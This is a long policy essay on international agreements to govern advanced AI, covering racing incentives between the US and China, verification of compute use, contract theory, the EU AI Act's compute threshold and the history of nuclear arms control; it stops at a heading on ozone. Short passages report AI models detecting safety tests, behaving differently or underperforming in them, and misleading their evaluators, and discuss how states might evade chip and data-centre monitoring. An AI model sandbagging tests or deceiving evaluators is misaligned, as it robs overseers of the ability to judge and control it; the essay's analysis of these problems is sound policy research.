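Many American officials and executives say a race is already under way. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because it does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since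 it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when Washington fears falling behind.

This is reasonable evidence that China has not openly committed to a race, but weaker evidence of what China wants. A government that wanted to race in secret would also sound relaxed in public, and a state may want to race but lack the chips. American chip sales may reflect Nvidia's commercial interests more than any wish for restraint.

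Belief in a race could also cause one. In the assurance game, if Washington became convinced that Beijing was racing, it would race too, which would give Beijing a good reason to do the same. Rendall and colleagues warn of this and think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because either could lose control of the AI it built.

But leaders act on the dangers they believe in. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Officials who thought this way would be playing the prisoner's dilemma, even if a better-informed government in their place would not. New evidence about whether hurried AI development is safe could therefore change which game they are playing, even if national ambitions stayed the same.

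### Promises under fast-shifting power

Both games leave out what happens when one side becomes much stronger than the other. Fearon studied this problem in the case of war. War is destructive, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem, in which a state gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it is stronger.

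For example, suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole future is worth 10. Today each has an even chance of winning a war. From next year, the rising state's chance will be 90%. A war would do damage worth 1 to the declining state.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the 1 lost in fighting, which leaves 4. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the declining state could expect only a tenth of 10 from fighting, minus the same 1, which leaves nothing. The rising state can then demand everything, and the declining state will give way. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks now. The rising state would gladly promise to go on sharing to avoid the war, but it would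 have no reason to keep that promise next year.

If the rising state's chance of victory were going to increase only to 55%, the declining state could expect up to 4.15 from peace and would not attack. Fearon's general condition for war is

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the cost of war to the declining state, and *δ* is the weight each puts on next year relative to this year (0.9 in the example). Large, fast shifts in power are the dangerous ones, and transformative AI might cause an unusually large and fast shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops it.

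The cost of nuclear war is a strong reason to doubt that a state would attack. In the example, any cost above 4 would make waiting the better choice, however fast power shifted. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, especially while leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They are less confident about what would happen if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Even when war is too costly, the commitment problem can ruin a peaceful deal in which the leading side promises to share the benefits later, and it gives the weaker side a motive for measures short of war, such as cyberattacks.

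In Fearon's model, states understand each other's motives perfectly. More talk about intentions would not help them, because the rising state's incentive to break its promise comes from its new strength. It might help if the rising state gave away or limited some of that strength as it grew.

For AI, that could mean giving a rival continuing access to one's best systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include such a rule among those that inspectors might one day verify. A more drastic possibility is joint control, in which a large training run could not start until several governments had approved it cryptographically. This would replace a promise with a technical limit. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the idea as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what would happen if one government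 failed to respond.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In principle, a state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere and see everything. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom do this. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by attacking or building up its own forces. The first state can allow inspections, which make cheating easier to detect but may also reveal its weaknesses.

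A deal can work only if inspection is thorough enough for the inspecting state to trust the deal, but limited enough that what that state learns doesn't tempt it to attack or build up its own forces. This trade-off between transparency and security can rule out any agreement. For example, if a deal needed an 87.5% chance of detecting violations, but anything above 70% would expose too much, no level of inspection would work.

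More surprisingly, the model also shows that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that fear of cheating only partly explains arms races, and that the more basic obstacle to a deal is what else inspectors would learn.

Iraq is one of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They find the same trade-off in great-power competition between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together, the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Other obstacles were present in the same cases, so the trade-off can't be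 assumed to have caused all of that arming.

The trade-off is harsher when inspectors are looking for something small, quick to make or similar to a civilian item, and when other secrets are kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without entering many other sensitive places. A state could turn the material into weapons at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

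AI has something in common with both. Leading data centres are large and few, and inspectors could count the chips inside without learning much about what they are used for. Checking how the chips are used could expose the industry's most valuable secrets, including the trained parameters (or "weights") of its models, and possibly military projects. States will therefore probably find it easier to agree on counting chips than on monitoring how companies use them.

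The trade-off can change over time. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Better inspection technology could also ease the trade-off by revealing more about compliance and less about everything else.

### What a forum could change

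In the assurance game, a forum could help a lot by letting officials meet regularly to explain their plans, report accidents and compare evidence about how easily people might lose control of AI. If the meetings led each side to put the chance that the other would pace at 60% instead of 40%, both would switch from racing to pacing. But a government that learned from the meetings that its rival intended to race would have good reason to race too.

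In the prisoner's dilemma, a meeting alone changes nothing, because each side already knows that the other would gain by cheating. A forum could help by getting its members to accept inspectors, define a breach in advance and agree on penalties. It could not reduce the value of a secret lead, which depends on the technology, or make a state with a decisive advantage honour an earlier promise. Joint control of computing hardware might enforce such a promise, but the leading state would have to accept that control before gaining a decisive advantage.

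None of this requires the forum to be new. In the models, the outcome depends on who belongs, what members reveal and what they can do about a breach. An existing body that included both the United States and China would work equally well, unless its rules or membership made frank discussion and inspection harder.

### What inspectors could observe

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies had described their use of AI chips accurately, that the uses they described complied with the rules, that nobody was using known data centres for undeclared work, and that nobody was running hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did worst, so excellent monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if the state could easily run hidden ones.

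Inspectors have a better starting point with new AI chips than with much nuclear equipment, because fewer companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies carry out many steps in making AI chips. The goods on the main nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. If these companies cooperated, a registry could track each new AI chip from the factory to a data centre.

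Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15%, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

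**Buildings and power.** Satellites can detect large data centres by their heat and distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. In a test by Joshua Clymer, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

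Those figures are for a site that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records can confirm that a building uses a lot of power day and night, but not why. Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar to AI training if inspectors have only a power meter. He found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. An inspectorate would need to know that rate before accusing a government.

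Inspectors allowed inside a data center can count chips, install cameras and talk to staff, but they need records to find out what the chips have computed. A company could save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the results match. Sensors could measure each machine's power use, and devices on the network could record the data passing between chips. Chips could also keep their own records. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but the company designed those counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

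Ansari reports that software has identified AI training in cooperative cloud data centres with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator determined to mislead it.

Even perfect training records would not settle the hardest question, whether a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that trained experts validate against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Safety tests help, but Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Inspectors could therefore verify that a company had run a required test long before anyone could agree on what passing it meant.

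### What is ready and what needs years of work

The methods are at very different stages of development. The most detailed estimates come from Ansari, from Baker and colleagues, and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness, time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many declared chips are there | Possible at once, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
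| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Potentially any kind of breach | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Timing signals between chips and known servers | Roughly where each chip is | Near-term; set-up and upkeep under $1 million over several years (Ansari) |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Whether a chip's work matches its owner's declaration | One version could be designed and tested in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
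| Tamper-resistant counters in new chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread widely (Ansari) |

The new counters would take five and a half to eight years in total. If chip companies started in January 2027, the counters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If AI did compress a century of progress into a decade, more than half of that progress would have happened by then. AI might help engineers design the counters faster, but factories would still have to produce the new chips and companies would still have to replace the old ones. Ansari adds that inspectors may have only a limited period in which so few companies make advanced chips, perhaps about as long as the development work.

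The estimate that location checks would be cheap covers only the software and a few dozen servers around the world, and the method depends on each chip keeping its identifying key secret. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably need better security before states could rely on the method to check each other.

Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, so many agreements would be verifiable even if states needed them very soon. This seems right in engineering terms, but it raises Coe and Vaynman's problem. Most methods that are ready now require inspectors to enter buildings and question staff, while most that would protect a state's secrets need years of development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise classes on-site inspection as both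 established and invasive. It suggests using American export controls to try out methods that a later international agreement could adopt.

Several groups are working on ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. One approach uses Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. Inspectors could learn that a model had passed a test without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Ansari reports that the version on the H100 chip cannot yet cover many chips working together, as they do in a frontier training run.

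Another approach is to repeat parts of a company's training in a small data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each government would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the machines. China might also hesitate to rely on security features built into American-designed chips. Governments could partly avoid this problem by attaching devices to the chips that both had examined, which is a good reason to develop such devices first.

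States do not have to rely on one perfect method. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Combining the layers could make detection much more likely. If each layer had only a 30% chance of revealing a breach, and they were fully independent, six together would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶). That is just above the 87.5% needed when a secret lead is worth 10. The three layers that depend on people would together have a 66% chance, which is enough when the lead is worth 4 but not when it is worth 10.

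Nobody knows the real percentages. No powerful state has tried to defeat any of the layers, and they may not be independent. A government that frightened its engineers out of reporting a breach would probably also affect what they said in interviews. Baker and colleagues accept that a state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. Belfield expects that building the international institutions to run such a system could take "years or decades", though governments could do it step by step.

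### What chip-based checks would miss

Almost all of these methods depend on dangerous AI needing many advanced chips. That becomes less true as better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it would need about 11,000 after two years and about 3,700 after three. By then, a project that satellites could once have spotted easily would be below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection is reliable.

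An agreement could respond by lowering its limits every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Governments might also try to slow the algorithmic progress itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check limits on research, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

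Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but if the method scales up, the size of any single data centre will reveal less about what its owner can build. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, and think inspectors may eventually have to watch fairly small sites.

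Monitoring how a trained model is used is a different problem. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A company or a thief could run a finished model on far fewer, and some harmful uses might need only a handful. To monitor every use, inspectors would have to know where every copy was. One approach Scher and Thiergart find promising is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. This cannot work if the developer has already published the weights.

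Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others had the same technology. Such an agreement would be worth having even if its checks worked for only a few years, provided governments used those years to prepare. But states would have to put the checks in place early, while dangerous systems still needed enough chips for inspectors to find them.

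## Contract theory: why any agreement will be incomplete

An agreement that relied on counting chips would need new limits every year as algorithms improved, and eventually it might need a different kind of check. Negotiators could not write those changes in advance, because the changes would depend on techniques not yet invented. Economists have studied the same difficulty in business contracts since the 1980s. They concluded that when a contract cannot cover everything, it matters a great deal who decides what it leaves out.

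### Who decides when the text is silent

Contracts are incomplete partly because the parties cannot foresee every situation, and describing even the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some things, such as whether someone worked hard, are also obvious to both parties but impossible to prove to a court, so there is little point in writing them down. An AI agreement would have all these problems. For instance, a promise to build only "safe" systems would be hard to enforce while no inspector can measure safety.

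In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used the term "residual control rights" for the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and argued that owning something means holding these rights over it. Hart and John Moore developed the idea in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

Suppose a mine sells coal to the power station next door. For £6 million it could buy equipment that suits only this customer and would make the coal worth £10 million more. The contract does not mention the equipment. Once the mine has bought it, the two companies must bargain over the extra £10 million, and if they split it evenly, the mine gets £5 million, which is less than it spent. So the mine doesn't invest, and the companies miss out on a joint gain of £4 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the mine owned the power station,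 it would keep the full £10 million and buy the equipment. But the station's managers would lose their bargaining power and have less reason to make improvements. Control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more.

A government that joined an AI agreement could face a similar problem. It might have to rebuild data centres so that inspectors could enter without seeing military work. It would pay for this at the start, but the benefit would depend on later rulings about what counted as a breach. If it expected its rivals to win those rulings, it would hesitate to rebuild.

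International law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. If a treaty did not mention a new training technique, each government would decide for itself whether to allow it, and in practice the company that owned the data centre would decide first. Developers and their governments therefore keep residual control over whatever the treaty leaves out, unless it gives that control to someone else.

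Not all economists accept the theory's foundations. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) showed that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to write a contract that works as well as a complete one, if they can predict what those events would be worth to them. They could agree on a procedure for revealing the details later. But this helps little with transformative AI, because governments disagree about whether a lead would be enormously valuable or catastrophic.

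### Bases, bombs and escape clauses

In *Contracting States* (2009), Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt applied incomplete-contract theory to deals in which states divide up sovereign rights, such as leases for foreign military bases. Leaving hard questions for later often makes such a deal possible, but it also gives one side more leverage when the questions come up again. A foreign power that has built runways and harbours cannot move them, while the host still holds the residual rights over its territory. In 1947 the United States obtained bases in the Philippines for a 99-year term. In 1966 the two governments agreed that the term would end in 1991. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty in 1991, and the Americans had left by the end of 1992.

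The same could happen to a jointly funded AI laboratory. The state hosting the computers could threaten to seize them, and its partners would have little to threaten in return. The partners could reduce this risk by splitting the hardware between countries or by making it unusable without several governments' approval.

Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) explains why states may prefer an agreement that expires when they don't know how its benefits will be divided. They can try the agreement for a fixed period and renegotiate once they have learned more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years because some industrial states without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to renounce them permanently under an untested treaty. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

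Escape clauses work when a shock is temporary and other members can recover from the damage done by suspending the rules. Trade agreements, for example, let a government facing a sudden flood of imports restrict them for a while without leaving the system. An escape clause in an AI agreement would be much riskier, because a state that suspended a limit on training for six months might gain a lead its rivals could never close. Putting a time limit on the agreement has a related weakness when power is shifting fast, since the agreement might expire just as one side became strong enough to refuse to renew it.

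### Too early or too late

Even a government with full authority to fill a gap has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing the technology is slow and expensive. Among his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

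Chesterman gives an example of each mistake. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after imposing a moratorium in 2001, and governments are now struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a version of the dilemma for AI, in which policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Collingridge's late regulator at least understands the problem, whereas a late regulator of AI might have good evidence only about systems that developers had already replaced. The panel gives several reasons why evidence arrives slowly, including that developers know much more about their systems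 than governments do and that models may have memorised the answers to public tests.

The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder tests, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release. These measures would shorten the delay between a new danger and the evidence for it, but not the delay between that evidence and a treaty.

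### What happens during a two-year negotiation

The panel cites one study, by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If a negotiation takes 24 months and the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of

2^(24/*d*)

During the talks, the length of the tasks agents can complete would grow by a factor of about 11 with a seven-month doubling time, or 64 with a four-month doubling time. The panel's chart puts the doubling time at 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. The more recent rate gives a factor of about 37. If agents could complete one-day tasks when talks opened, they could complete tasks of 11 to 64 working days by the time talks closed. The upper figure is about three months of a programmer's work.

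A draft that defined dangerous systems by the tasks they could perform would therefore be badly out of date before anyone signed it. Negotiators might also have to agree several times on what AI could do, because the experts' first briefing would describe systems much weaker than those in use by the end of the talks.

The figure is a weaker guide to danger. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and its main metric is the length at which a system succeeds half the time. A system that fails half its attempts is not ready to work unsupervised. The tasks also come mostly from software, and a system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. The trend may not last either. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

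Many parts of a treaty would also age much more slowly. A duty to report serious accidents within three days, or a hotline between two capitals, does not depend on how long a task AI can complete. The calculation applies to provisions tied to particular AI abilities, which suggests putting as few of those as possible in the part of a treaty that is hardest to change.

### How a compute threshold ages

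The European Union's AI Act shows how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that the original plan regulated AI by use. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still working on the text, and they added separate rules that used training compute to identify the most powerful models.

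Article 51 of the law (in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it and reporting serious incidents. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that training takes so much planning that developers should know in advance when they will exceed the threshold.

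The threshold can go wrong in two directions. The first is to miss powerful models. Suppose one company trains model A with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and another trains model B with 5 × 10²⁴. Only A crosses the threshold. But if B uses a hundred times as much computing power on each question, it may give better answers than A. The threshold counts only training operations, so this extra computing doesn't change B's legal status. Bengio and colleagues warn that using more computing power per question, known as inference-time scaling, may make such thresholds less effective. More efficient algorithms have a similar effect.

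The other mistake is to include too many models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary developers cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for a few leading companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany therefore wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own firms. Raising it would remove many weaker models from the rules, but it would also make it easier for a powerful model that relied on inference-time scaling to stay below it.

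Lawmakers could replace compute with a test of what a model can do, but tests also become outdated. According to the United Nations panel, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Bengio and colleagues write that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world, and that models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to encourage its models to do worse in tests.

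Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the Act's compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. The list doesn't include inference-time scaling, but it is open-ended. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model exceptionally poses none. The Act was therefore incomplete, but it made the Commission responsible for filling the gap.

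The Commission was slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one, although governments and experts had asked for it and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

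Meanwhile, the EU revised the Act through full legislation, a slower route. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to simplify its implementation, is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Procedure was evidently not the main obstacle to changing the threshold, since the Commission could have changed it without a new law.

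### From incomplete to inadequate

Company charters and constitutions have gaps too, yet many work for decades. Whether a gap matters depends largely on whether someone can fill it before it does serious harm.

One AI agreement could provide for 95% of the situations that arise, but leave its members needing two years to agree on anything else. Another could provide for only 60%, but have a standing committee that can settle the rest in two weeks. If the 5% that the first omits includes an intelligence explosion that lasts four months, its members won't agree on a response in time. The second might work despite being less complete, but its members would still have to obey the committee, and a state about to gain a decisive lead might not.

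An agreement with gaps in dangerous places is therefore inadequate only if nobody has both the authority and the will to fill those gaps in time. That is plausible for an intelligence explosion, but much less so for biased hiring software, where a government can usually correct a bad rule after a year or two.

Some gaps are also useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that international coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves less room for countries to experiment with different rules. If nobody knows which safety test works best, a treaty that requires one test worldwide could do more harm than a treaty that lets each country choose.

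### Ways to keep an agreement up to date

States have several ways to revise a treaty without starting again. Each reduces delay or postpones a dispute, but gives something up in return.

A treaty can delegate technical updates by stating the basic duties in its main text and putting the numbers in an annex that a smaller body revises. The international convention on safety at sea shows how much the voting rule for amendments matters. Amendments to the 1960 version needed acceptance by two-thirds of its members, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever got it. Under the 1974 version, governments that do nothing count as agreeing, so technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half the world's merchant shipping do.

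The drawback is that a government may be bound by a rule it never actively approved. Under the shipping convention, a state can opt out of a change by objecting in time, but an AI agreement that let the leading developer's government do this might achieve little. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allows a large majority to tighten some limits for everyone, though the United States and China might refuse to join an AI agreement on those terms. Negotiators could borrow the shipping convention's other idea and give extra weight to the states with the most computing power, which would reassure those two countries but leave other states with less influence.

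Delegation also risks capture, in which the regulated companies gain control of the regulator. The United Nations panel found that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. A committee that set limits on training would probably get much of its advice from the companies it was limiting.

A treaty can require its members to reconsider it at fixed intervals. This preserves consent but reduces certainty for, say, a company that is planning a data centre and wants to know which rules will apply when it opens. The interval is hard to choose. At the rates the panel reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow three- to eightfold in a year, and roughly double or triple even in six months. Members could instead agree to meet whenever AI passed a particular test, but developers might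 manipulate the results. Reviews also allow members to reopen old disputes, and a member that has become stronger will expect better terms.

Under a framework convention, states sign a first treaty and negotiate protocols later, and no state is bound by a protocol it hasn't accepted. But governments sign the first treaty without knowing what will follow, and the protocols may take years. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol came into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Supporters of a framework convention on AI would have to explain why its protocols would arrive sooner.

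**General principles with an interpreter.** A treaty could require states to keep AI under human control and leave a court or committee to decide what that means in each case. Broad wording stays relevant longer because it doesn't name a particular technology, but it can cover conduct it shouldn't. Chesterman's example is a 1984 American computer-crime law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. Companies would not know exactly what was legal until the court or committee ruled.

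An interpreter can also lose the support of the states it judges. The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was creating obligations that members had never accepted. It blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new appeals. A leading power that lost a case before an AI tribunal could disable the tribunal in the same way, and governments might try to influence its rulings by choosing sympathetic judges.

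An agreement could use different methods for different provisions. Chip counts and testing procedures are good candidates for delegation because they go out of date quickly and a mistaken number is usually easy to correct. The basic bargain over who must admit inspectors is a poor candidate because few governments would let a majority change it without their approval.

### Could AI advisers speed up revision?

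AI might shorten the work before a decision. It could check a draft treaty against thousands of imagined situations, find conflicting terms, and suggest new wording overnight. The first version might then have fewer gaps, and a standing committee could consider updates every week instead of every year.

AI would save limited time if people still had to make the political decisions. Suppose a two-year negotiation consists of six months of analysis and drafting and 18 months of bargaining, approval by leaders and ratification. Even if AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the rest would still take 18 months. At the rates the panel reports, the length of tasks AI could complete would grow between 6- and 23-fold in that time. Better drafting would also have done little for the EU's compute threshold, since changing a number takes one line.

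Governments would also have to trust the advice. The panel reports that AI models can mislead the people evaluating them, and that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect. A minister negotiating limits on AI companies would have good reason to distrust an AI adviser built by one of them. Rival governments could each use their own adviser and compare the advice, which might at least expose errors and traps in a draft.

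The governments could go further and let an AI system interpret the agreement and issue rulings that bind everyone. The rulings would be very fast, but residual control would then pass to whoever trained and updated the system. The governments would first have to agree on who that should be.

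## The historical record: how earlier dangers were governed

Governments have dealt with dangerous technologies before, and their record helps test arguments that otherwise rest on theory. Four cases are especially useful because governments acted at very different speeds, with very different results. The dates when people first recognised each danger are partly a matter of judgement, but moving them by a few years would not change the pattern.

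| Danger | When people recognised it | Main binding rule in force | Time between | What prompted the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1939, soon after the discovery of fission | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 years | Hiroshima, then the arrival of new nuclear powers |
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974, a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1989, Montreal Protocol | Over 14 years | Scientific evidence and the prospect of substitutes |
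| Biological weapons | 1925, a ban on using them | 1975, Biological Weapons Convention | 50 years | An American decision to give up its own |
| Nuclear accidents | 1957, a reactor fire at Windscale in Britain | 1986, a convention on early notification | 29 years | The Chernobyl disaster six months earlier |

### Nuclear weapons

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the nuclear danger plain. Within six months the United Nations had set up a commission on atomic energy, and in June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented it with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

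The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could block it in the Security Council and it went no further. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews several explanations for the failure. One is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others are the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. There was also a commitment problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb programme and admit inspectors while relying on an American promise to disarm later.

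The IAEA, which opened in 1957, had a much more modest role. It was to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that states did not use its help for weapons. It owned no mines, and most states had no duty to admit its inspectors until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and negotiate towards disarmament. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

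The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came late. By the time it opened for signature in 1968, four countries besides the United States had tested bombs. Its coverage is wide, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors also missed a great deal at first. During the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. States responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement, but it is voluntary. Enforcement has been weak against a determined state, since years of sanctions have not made North Korea disarm.

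The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a lasting legitimacy problem because it lets five countries keep weapons it forbids to all other members. Members meet every few years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over single regional disputes (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

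Yet the overall result is better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty does not fully explain this, because American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own.

### Ozone

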